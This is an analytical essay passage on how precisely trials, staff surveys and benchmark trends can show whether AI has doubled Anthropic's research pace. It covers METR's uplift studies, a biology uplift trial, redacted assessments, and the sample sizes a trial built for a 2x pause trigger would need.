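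### METR's pilot with two AI models

METR's *Notes*, which list its informal research to mid-November 2026, include no further trial of developers working with and without AI on their own tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was not a trial of this kind.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published at the end of November, avoids asking anyone to work without AI. METR randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to make the same script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

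This design addresses several of the earlier problems. Participants cannot choose their tasks, nobody has to give up AI, and counting active time leaves out the hours an agent works alone. It is also closer to AI research than maintaining open-source software is. But as with the web server, the result depends on one task, which may suit the newer model unusually well.

The 1.8x figure is Fable 5's speedup over Opus 4.6, so it cannot be compared directly with a threshold for speedup over working without AI. Speedups multiply, so if Opus 4.6 made people only 1.11 times as fast on this task as they were without AI, Fable 5 would make them about twice as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down, Fable 5's speedup over no AI would be below 1.8x. Finding out which is true would still require someone to do the task without AI. METR's late-2025 estimate of 1.07x cannot replace that test, because it comes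 from different tasks and tools and is probably too low.

An AI developer could instead base the trigger on the comparison itself, for example by requiring a review whenever a new model doubles researchers' speed relative to a named older one. That would be easier to test, but the older model would have to stay fixed. If each model were compared only with the one before it, a series of 1.5x gains would never trigger a review, even though the total gain would reach 2.25x after two models.

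## Biology trials: a precedent for tying safeguards to small human studies

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models had, partly because of a trial with 8 to 10 people per group. The trial measured help with a biology task, so its ratios compare scores rather than speeds. It is still a useful precedent for a pause trigger because Anthropic compared the result with numerical thresholds and considered it when choosing safeguards. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial with 153 novices, whose results were consistent with AI either having no effect on success rates or doubling them.

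### Anthropic's trial and its two thresholds

Participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan. The control group used only the internet, while the other groups could also use a Claude model without its usual safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports these scores:

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
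| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70x |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53x |

In its threat analysis, Anthropic judged that uplift of 2.8x or less was acceptable and that uplift of 5x or more would create significant additional risk. The range between them resembles an indifference zone. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53x was below the 2.8x limit, but Anthropic considered it close enough that it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

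In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that Anthropic did not explain where these levels came from or give the maximum possible score. If the maximum is 100%, a control score of 25% limits the ratio to 4x, so no AI model could have reached the 5x level. Speedups have no such limit, because task time can keep shrinking towards zero.

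### "Cannot rule it out" as a decision rule

As a precaution, Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger safeguards until the company had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" a threshold.

Anthropic did not publish an interval for the 2.53x ratio or explain what the ± figures mean. If they are standard deviations between participants, the average of a group of ten has a standard error of 13/√10, or 4.1 percentage points. That is 16.4% of the control group's score and 6.5% of the Opus 4 group's. The standard error of the log ratio is then roughly

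√(0.164² + 0.065²) = 0.177

The ± figures could also be 95% margins or standard errors, which would make the ratio less certain. The table shows the resulting intervals and how often the precaution rule, set at 2.8x, would give a false alarm. The false-alarm rates use the standard error for Opus 4.

| Meaning of ± | Standard error, log scale | Opus 4 interval | Sonnet 4 interval | False alarms at 1x | At 1.5x | At 2x |
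|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.177 | 1.8x to 3.6x | 1.2x to 2.4x | under 0.1% | 6% | 52% |
| 95% margin | 0.285 | 1.4x to 4.4x | 0.95x to 3.0x | 5% | 41% | 78% |
| Standard error | 0.559 | 0.8x to 7.6x | 0.5x to 5.3x | 55% | 80% | 91% |

Even on the most favourable reading, a model with a true uplift of 2x, which is well within the acceptable range, would set off an alarm about half the time. Using a multiplier of about 2.2, which is more accurate than 1.96 for groups this small, would raise that rate to 61%.

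The interval for Opus 4 includes 2.8x on all three readings, so a formal precaution rule would have led to the same decision Anthropic made. Anthropic also decided that Sonnet 4 did not need the stronger safeguards, but the rule would have led to that decision only if the ± figures are standard deviations. If Anthropic had only needed to rule out 5x instead of 2.8x, Opus 4 would have passed on the first two readings.

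On the first reading, the control group accounts for 86% of the variance in the log ratio for Opus 4, because its scores were lower and the same error in points is a larger fraction of a low score. Adding people to the control group would therefore have improved precision more than adding people to the AI group. Both models' ratios use the same control group, so an unusually weak control group would have inflated both.

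### What the alarm cost

The trial was only one reason for the safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing its previous model, the company had already decided to apply the safeguards to its next most advanced model, even if it had not established that they were necessary. Opus 4 also did better on some other biology tests, and some outside experts said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic might well have made the same decision without the trial.

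A false alarm also had relatively mild consequences. The safeguards included tighter security and filters that block a narrow class of responses. The filters used a moderate amount of extra computing power and blocked some legitimate requests by mistake. Anthropic could still release the model, and it said it might remove the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary. A developer might accept a 52% false-alarm rate for such measures but reasonably refuse it for a pause.

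Ho and Berg found the evidence weak but still thought Anthropic's precaution was largely justified. They also warned that developers have an incentive to test too little or underreport results. The precaution rule partly counters this incentive by rewarding larger trials, but only if someone enforces the rule and checks how the developer calculated uncertainty.

### A larger trial in a laboratory

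Writing a good plan does not show that someone could carry it out. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people that found no evidence that AI helped. All the participants did surprisingly well, with or without AI, and Anthropic did not consider the pilot strong evidence either way. Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues.

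Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 novices to use both AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The novices worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

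The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because the interval includes 2, a precautionary rule that raises an alarm unless the trial rules out a doubling of the completion rate would have raised one here, even though the AI group did slightly worse.

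### Why 153 people were too few

For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of people needed per group for 80% power is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% takes about 320 people per group. With 76 per group, the standard error of the difference is 4.8 percentage points, so the true difference of 6.6 points is only 1.37 standard errors from zero. The power is Φ(1.37 − 1.96), or about 28%.

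Hong and colleagues calculated about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to 12.4%. Their figure is higher mainly because they had planned a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit and so requires a smaller difference. Even with that test, the AI group would have needed 13 completions for a significant result against the control group's five, and a true doubling would have produced about ten on average.

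They had originally calculated that they needed about 75 people per group for 90% power, assuming completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, also roughly a doubling. The plan went wrong because the tasks were much harder than the pilot work had suggested. Experts and experienced forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12% without AI and 27% with it.

If AI doubles a success rate p, the formula simplifies to 7.84 × (3/p − 5) people per group. That is about 86 people when p is 18.8% and about 320 when p is 6.6%. With 320 people per group and a p of 6.6%, a trial would produce about 63 completions in total if AI doubled the rate, compared with the nine in this trial.

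### What a yes-or-no outcome leaves out

Of the 153 participants, 144 were recorded as "not completed" on the main outcome, whether they had barely started or nearly finished. Measuring completion time distinguishes faster finishers from slower ones. If log task times vary as much as they did in Google's trial, with a standard deviation of 0.69, about 16 people per group are enough to detect a doubling of speed with 80% power.

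Doubling people's speed can more than double their success rate. If everyone would eventually finish and their times had that same spread, doubling their speed would raise the share finishing within eight weeks from 6.6% to about 31%. Doubling that share to 13.2% would take a speedup of only 1.3x. The relationship depends on how widely times vary, so anyone who sets a trigger at "2x" has to specify whether it refers to speed or success rate.

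Hong and colleagues' data show that a yes-or-no outcome can miss differences in speed. On the preliminary task, 82% of people with AI and 78% of those without it eventually succeeded, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.33). But the median time to success was significantly shorter with AI, at 2.0 days rather than 3.1 (p = 0.016). On one core task, the p-value was 0.059 for success and 0.012 for time. Participants worked on several tasks in parallel, so these times partly reflect which tasks they chose to work on first. For the three tasks that few people completed, neither success rates nor times differed significantly.

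### What the later models added

So few people completed the core sequence that, after the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a model to the successes and failures on all five tasks, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% Bayesian interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier is in that range.

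This interval's upper end is 3.5 times its lower end, compared with 11 times for the main outcome, but it still includes both no effect and a doubling. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps, and the interval's width suggests roughly a one-in-seven chance that AI at least doubles the success rate. The estimate remains uncertain partly because the model predicts the effect on a new task from only five tasks, most of which few people completed.

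In a separate model, Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into steps and estimated whether people with AI tended to get further. The model also used data from people who never finished. The estimated probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but these results are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

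The extra information depends on assuming that AI changes the odds of getting past each step of a task by the same factor. In this trial, the AI group was ahead at every step of one task except the last, where it was behind. A trigger based on steps would need to specify beforehand how much partial progress counts.

Even a precise result might not measure what a safety decision depends on. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that trials measure how well people use AI now, while decision-makers often want to know how well people would use it after several more years of practice. Hong and colleagues gave participants four hours of training and warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

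Both upper limits of 2.62 are slightly below the 2.8x that Anthropic had treated as acceptable, although that threshold was for scores on written plans in its own trial. But when Anthropic introduced version 3 of its safety policy in February 2026, it described the evidence from the laboratory trial it had supported as ambiguous, especially because more powerful models come out before such studies finish.

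## How Anthropic's doubling was judged in 2026 without a trial

During 2026, Anthropic and METR tried to judge whether AI had doubled Anthropic's pace of progress. They used staff surveys, counts of code and trends in benchmark scores, but no randomized trial. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Whether that counts as a doubling depends on the decision rule. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

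### A survey of 16 staff

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied partly on a survey of 16 staff to conclude that the model had not reached a threshold for research automation. Five first gave an answer other than "unlikely". After Anthropic followed up, 15 put the probability below 50%, and one never answered directly.

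METR reviewed the report and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticized the small sample, the coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing of the survey, and objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one. The follow-up questioned only the people who had given worrying answers, so it could lower the number of worrying answers but not raise it. Anthropic would have had to question all 16 again to learn whether some of the other 11 had been too dismissive.

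Even at face value, the counts are consistent with a lot of disagreement. If the 16 were a random sample of similar staff, the 95% interval for the share who would first answer something other than "unlikely" runs from 11% to 59%. In the later answers, none of 15 people put the probability at 50% or more. If a share p of similar staff would do so, the chance of finding none among 15 is (1 − p)¹⁵, which stays above 5% until p reaches 18%, so I take 18% as the upper limit on that share. If the person who never answered directly also disagreed, the limit rises to 26%.

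A larger survey would narrow these ranges, but the answer options would still be too coarse. "Below 50%" covers both someone who thinks the chance is 2% and someone who thinks it is 45%. If 15 people each saw a 40% chance that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, all 15 answers would count as reassuring, although most people would want much better odds before ruling the danger out.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own evaluations suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. Without this evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic had also relied on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

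METR also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Even if the staff were right that Opus 4.6 could not replace researchers, that would not have shown how much faster it made them.

### Staff estimates from 2x to 12x

Anthropic also asked its staff how much more productive AI made them. In one system card, it reported a median of 2x among heavy users and a mean above 3x. Participants in *wunan's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, suspected these figures were inflated.

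A few large answers can produce a gap like that. If five people report 1.2x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x and 8x, the median is 2x, the geometric mean is 2.4x and the arithmetic mean is 3.1x. Someone could report any of the three as the "average" speedup, but only the arithmetic mean would exceed a trigger set at 2.5x.

The gap also gives a rough idea of how much the answers varied. If they follow a normal distribution on the log scale, a median of 2x and a mean of 3x imply a standard deviation of about 0.9, with about two thirds of answers between 0.8x and 4.9x. Part of that spread comes from people guessing badly, so the standard deviation is probably larger than τ, the spread in how much AI really helps them.

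By March 2026, the median answer to Anthropic's survey was 4x. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticized Anthropic in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* for not disclosing what it asked or how long people spent answering. Redwood also wanted Anthropic to state its own view of how much AI was accelerating its staff, and to leave such surveys out of system cards if it thought they showed little.

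In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model estimated an average speedup of about 12x. That was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Taken literally, a 12x speedup means finishing a month's work in less than two days.

Staff voted in the polls with emoji reactions, and METR regarded the results as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two reasons for this view. People answered with little effort, and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's pace of progress. The developers in METR's first trial had overestimated their speedup by a factor of about 1.5, even after doing many tasks without AI for comparison. Few people at Anthropic would have had a similar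 recent comparison.

### What eight times as much code implies

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to infer researchers' speedup from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Kwa's note gives his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

His simplest model treats research output as a product of code and everything else a researcher does, such as planning experiments and interpreting results:

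output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^β. Kwa assumed β was about half, which gives √8, or 2.83x.

Under Amdahl's law, faster coding can at most double the speed of a job that is half coding. The law assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of code for every hour of other work. If that were true, code output could not have more than doubled either. Kwa takes the eightfold rise in code output as evidence that researchers can partly substitute code for other work, for instance by running more experiments instead of thinking longer about which one to run.

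Kwa then varied how easily code could replace other work, and the researcher's overall speedup stayed between 2.75x and 2.91x. If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift their time away from coding, so an eightfold rise in code requires a coding speedup of perhaps 23x, which frees many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a coding speedup of about 5x is enough. When he assumed that AI helps less with the most important code, he got an overall speedup of 2.33x to 2.66x, and he settled on about 2.5x.

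The result depends much more on β, the share of time spent coding. Kwa acknowledged substantial uncertainty about this share but used one half throughout. If it were a third, 8^β would be exactly 2, and if it were a quarter, about 1.7.

He also listed reasons why eight times the code might be worth less than it seems:

- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines on tasks that allowed AI. Dividing by Kwa's central figure of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise in code, and a speedup of 1.84x to 2.08x.
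- People may write code that hardly matters because it has become so cheap. At METR, staff have used AI to build tools such as a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on each other.
- Researchers may spend more time coding than is useful because coding with AI is fun.

The second and third possibilities seem especially damaging because they would explain the eightfold rise differently. Kwa's model assumes that people write extra code only when it is worth their time. If people also write code that isn't worth their time, the extra code is weak evidence of research output.

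A researcher's speedup is also larger than the resulting speedup in progress, because progress depends on computing power too. Kwa used a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that progress rises roughly with the 0.55 power of labour speed when computing power is fixed. A 2.83x researcher speedup would then make progress 1.77x as fast, and Kwa's preferred 2.5x would make it about 1.66x as fast. Doubling the pace of progress would take a researcher speedup of 3.5x. The 12x from the Slack polls would make progress 3.9x as fast, well above anything METR found when it looked at the models themselves.

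### How METR compared two trends

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 people. Their main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores rose an estimated 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

Considering all the evidence METR saw, most of its staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3x or 3x. This range is wider than the 1.5x to 2.8x interval because it allows for uncertainty that the interval leaves out.

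A common way to estimate such an acceleration is to fit a line that can bend at a break date t₀:

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − t₀)

The slope is b points per year before the break and b + c afterwards, so the acceleration is (b + c)/b. Errors in either slope carry over into the ratio.

A slope's precision depends on how many models there are, how far their scores lie from the line and, above all, how much time they cover. Suppose six models appear at even intervals over a year, with scores that typically lie 2 points from the line. The standard error of the slope is then 2.4 points per year. It rises to 2.8 with only three models over the same year, and to 4.8 with six models over half a year. Recent accelerations are therefore hard to measure even if a laboratory produces many models.

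METR's interval implies a standard error of about 0.16 for the logarithm of the ratio, which is about as precise as its first trial would have been for developers in general with a τ of 0.5. But the interval understates the true uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that it covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks was distributed, it also got estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

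### The break date and the choice of models

Anthropic's own figures from earlier in 2026 show how much the break date matters. *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*, a post on LessWrong, compares two of them:

| Break placed at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28x |

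The slope before the break hardly changes. The slope after it more than doubles because, with the later date, it depends mainly on the gap between Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released two months apart. Over two months, an error of one point in either score would change the slope by 6 points per year. The post estimates a gap of about 8 points from Anthropic's chart, which works out to only about 3x.

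Choosing the break date because the scores seem to bend there also tends to exaggerate the acceleration, for the same reason that significant results from small trials tend to be too large. Fixing the date before seeing the later scores would avoid this.

The earlier trend is uncertain as well. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted it to just eight models and got a slope of 13.6 points per year. Dividing the later slope of 28.8 by 13.6 instead of 15.5 gives 2.1x instead of 1.86x, which crosses the 2x threshold. Anthropic may have recalculated the index between the two cards, in which case a 2x trigger would need to specify which version to use.

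A single large jump can also look like a lasting acceleration. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend, or about five months ahead of it, while the later Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above it. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* took this to mean that Mythos had probably not sped up research enough to improve the Opus models. Moving to a much larger model could produce such a jump once, and progress might then continue at the old pace.

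METR had better evidence on this because it could include models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Their scores made a lasting acceleration look more plausible than a single jump, and help explain why METR's 1.9x was higher than the 1.7x in Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 5.5. These three models also strongly affect the later slope because they come at the end of the period, and outsiders cannot test them.

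METR's estimate falls to 1.4x when the analysis includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that the index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the index did understate the earlier models, part of the 1.9x would come from a baseline that was too low.

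Anthropic's index also differs from the original. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that it contains more coding and other multi-step tasks. He would watch it more closely than Epoch's because those skills matter most if AI is to speed up its own development.

The pace of benchmark progress had nearly doubled before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best scores from any developer began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI links this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and to more training by trial and error. A new training method can therefore raise the pace by as much as METR found at Anthropic. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so METR compared the past year with a period that was already fast by Epoch AI's measure.

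Curves other than a line with one bend could also describe the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares several curves and finds strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on three of four measures. But several curves fit each measure well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate from these data. A trigger at exactly 2x requires that precision.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

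Anthropic's policy requires automation to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

In interviews, one researcher recalled that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but tried many more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure for how much AI contributed, and METR called its own judgement substantially uncertain.

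If the overall acceleration is 2x and AI accounts for 80% of it on the log scale, AI alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or 1.74x, which is less than a doubling. In April, Anthropic wrote in its Mythos Preview card that it was "well short of" a sustained doubling attributable to AI. On METR's figures, Anthropic could still have said in October that AI alone had not doubled the pace. The policy's current wording does not require AI to have caused the whole doubling, so the same figures could satisfy it.

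A trial could have tested the 80% guess. With Greenblatt's exponent, AI contributes 1.74x only if researchers work about 2.7 times as fast. A measured speedup of 1.3x would have been evidence for hiring or other causes. The exponent is a rough estimate, so the trial could not have produced an exact percentage.

### Which alarms would have gone off

METR's interval of 1.5x to 2.8x is entirely above 1x, so the any-speedup rule would trigger a pause. The precaution rule would too, because the interval does not rule out a doubling. The proof rule would not, because the interval includes speeds well below 2x. The point-estimate rule would narrowly fail to trigger a pause at 1.9x, but it might trigger one if someone treated METR's overall judgement of "around twice" as the best estimate.

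The measurement was too imprecise to reliably distinguish 1.5x from 2x. With a standard error of 0.16, the precaution rule would give a false alarm 56% of the time when the true acceleration was 1.5x, and the proof rule would miss a true acceleration of 2.5x about 71% of the time. Both figures assume that the standard error captures all the uncertainty, but METR's alternative analyses suggest that it does not.

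If Anthropic kept producing models at the same rate, measuring the later trend over two years instead of one would reduce the standard error of its slope by a factor of about 2.8. But if the pace really had doubled, the company would make as much progress during that extra year as it used to make in two. A trial has less of this problem because researchers can add participants instead of running it longer.

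### What Anthropic redacted

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that redactions had affected its findings and describe some of them, but it acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the acceleration would expose commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, worsening the risks that concerned METR.

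That argument has some force for details of training methods. It also means that outsiders cannot question this assessment's method, obtain its data or run a different analysis, as Recht, Reinhart and TFD did for METR's trials. A laboratory can usually publish a trial's task times and AI conditions without explaining how it trains its models, which is a considerable advantage for a trigger that outsiders are supposed to trust.

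Anthropic declined a small number of METR's requests for data, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold

Anthropic's public statements had stayed below 2x. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the figures from its two most recent system cards. Together with the earlier statements and METR's assessment, they form this sequence:

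| Statement in 2026 | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview card, April | "well short of" 2x, counting only AI's contribution |
| Public risk report, August | less than 2x |
| Private version of the same report | just below 2x |
| Opus 5.5 card, September | at least 1.5x |
| Haiku 5.5 card | about 1.7x |
| METR, November | 1.9x on benchmarks, about 2x overall |

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI but put it below 2x. It was less certain in the private version, where it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a 1.97x speedup. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". That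 seems right, since none of these methods can distinguish 1.97x from 2x.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

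Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' November assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and went further, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. The thezvi post also describes the acceleration as real and reports that it surprised people who had expected much less, including METR's own team. Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. METR therefore does not seem to have merely confirmed what it already believed.

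Cotra's reading is still open to doubt. The policy refers to AI's overall capabilities, while METR's finding covers well-specified tasks, where benchmarks are easiest to build and score. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. On the other hand, METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and it thought the index had sometimes understated growth in the models' practical effects.

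McCandlish did not say in his statement whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including an account of where it stood under its policy.

The policy also counts an expected doubling, and Anthropic relied on that expectation when it told investors that it had met the threshold. This meant no one had to settle whether the current figure was 1.9x or 2.1x, but outsiders are even less able to check a forecast than a measurement.

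## How many people a trial built for a trigger would need

None of the productivity trials so far was planned around a 2x threshold. If tasks are short and the benefit of AI varies moderately from person to person, a trial planned that way would need about 8 people to distinguish a doubling from no speedup, about 35 to distinguish it from a 1.5x speedup, and nearly 250 to distinguish it from a 1.8x speedup. Longer tasks, frequent testing and stricter limits on errors all raise these numbers.

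### Deriving the sample size

Suppose J researchers each do m tasks with AI and m without, in random order. Doctors use the same design in n-of-1 trials, where each patient switches repeatedly between treatments. These trials need fewer patients because each patient acts as their own control (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016, *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*). The design works only if a treatment's effect wears off after the switch, so using AI on one task must not change how fast someone does the next task without it.

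The estimate varies for two reasons. A single task's log time typically misses its forecast by σ, so the average over m tasks has a variance of σ²/m. A person's measured log speedup is the difference between two such averages, one with AI and one without, and its noise therefore has a variance of 2σ²/m. People's true log speedups also differ, which adds τ². Averaging over J people divides the total by J:

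variance of the estimate = (τ² + 2σ²/m) / J

Let δ be the logarithm of the ratio between the two speedups the trial has to tell apart. For 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, δ must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Squaring this and solving for J gives

J = 7.85(τ² + 2σ²/m) / δ²

For a trial meant to distinguish a 2x speedup from a 1.5x one, δ is the logarithm of 2/1.5, or 0.288. If σ is 0.62, τ is 0.5 and m is 8, the trial needs J = 7.85 × 0.346/0.0828, or about 33 people.

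A sample this small needs a multiplier slightly above 1.96, as in METR's first trial. With 33 people, the multiplier is 2.037, the value that *The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles* uses for 32 degrees of freedom. This correction adds two people in every case below. The table gives the formula's answer, rounded up, with the corrected number in brackets.

| To tell apart | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.8 |
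|---|---|---|---|
| 2x and 1x | 4 (6) | 6 (8) | 13 (15) |
| 2x and 1.5x | 18 (20) | 33 (35) | 70 (72) |
| 2x and 1.8x | 132 (134) | 245 (247) | 521 (523) |

The value of σ comes from METR's first trial, whose coding tasks averaged two hours. The value of τ is an assumption, because nobody has measured how much people differ when the typical speedup is near 2x. Medical researchers also have to plan with guesses. *Daily socket comfort in transtibial amputee with a vacuum-assisted suspension system*, the protocol for a trial of artificial legs, takes the variation between patients from an earlier study and the expected benefit from the researchers' clinical experience. A laboratory could start with 20 people, estimate τ from their results and then decide how many more to recruit, as long as it chose the method for making that decision before the trial began.

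A trial with the same 35 people can use a lenient or a strict trigger. If the trigger fires only when the whole 95% interval lies above 1.5x, the trial gives a false alarm 2.5% of the time when the true speedup is 1.5x, and it misses 20% of true doublings. Under the precaution rule these rates swap, with 2.5% misses at 2x and 20% false alarms at 1.5x. Keeping misses to at most 2.5% and false alarms to at most 5% requires a standard error of 0.08, which takes about 32, 57 or 118 people for the three values of τ.

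These numbers are correct only if everyone does the same number of tasks and nobody withholds the tasks where AI helps most. Developers in METR's second trial did withhold such tasks.

### More tasks or more people

Having each person do more tasks shrinks only the 2σ²/m part of the variance, so the number of people, J, can't fall below 7.85τ²/δ². The minimum for distinguishing a 2x speedup from a 1.5x one is 24 people if τ is 0.5 and 61 if τ is 0.8, before the small-sample correction.

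The next table shows the trade-off for τ = 0.5, with the correction included. Becker and colleagues report that training, calls and listing tasks took each developer less than five hours, so the last column is five hours per person plus two hours per task.

| Tasks per person in each condition | People | Tasks in total | Hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 198 | 890 |
| 2 | 63 | 252 | 820 |
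| 4 | 44 | 352 | 920 |
| 8 | 35 | 560 | 1,300 |
| 16 | 31 | 992 | 2,140 |

The trial that takes the fewest working hours has 63 people doing four tasks each. A laboratory short of willing participants might still choose 8 tasks per condition, or 16 per person, which is close to the 15 per person in METR's first trial. Going from 8 to 16 tasks per condition nearly doubles the work and saves only four people.

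Research projects often take weeks, and few people would spend months in a trial, so each person may have time for only one task with AI and one without. The trial would then need 99 people instead of 35. Even 99 is probably too low, because σ comes from short tasks in projects the developers knew well, and research is harder to forecast. If σ were 1, so that a task often took nearly three times as long as forecast or about a third as long, the trial would need about 216 people.

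Splitting long projects into two-hour pieces would bring the number of people needed back down, but the trial would then measure speed on the pieces rather than on whole projects. The two could differ because AI may help a great deal with each piece but very little with deciding which pieces are worth doing.

Keeping the number of tasks equal in the two conditions also takes planning. Becker and colleagues first assigned 25 tasks in blocks to increase statistical power, but switched to coin flips for the rest because developers' task lists were too short. A laboratory that wants exactly eight tasks in each condition has to either collect all 16 from each person before it starts or pair tasks with similar forecasts and flip a coin within each pair.

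### Testing every new model

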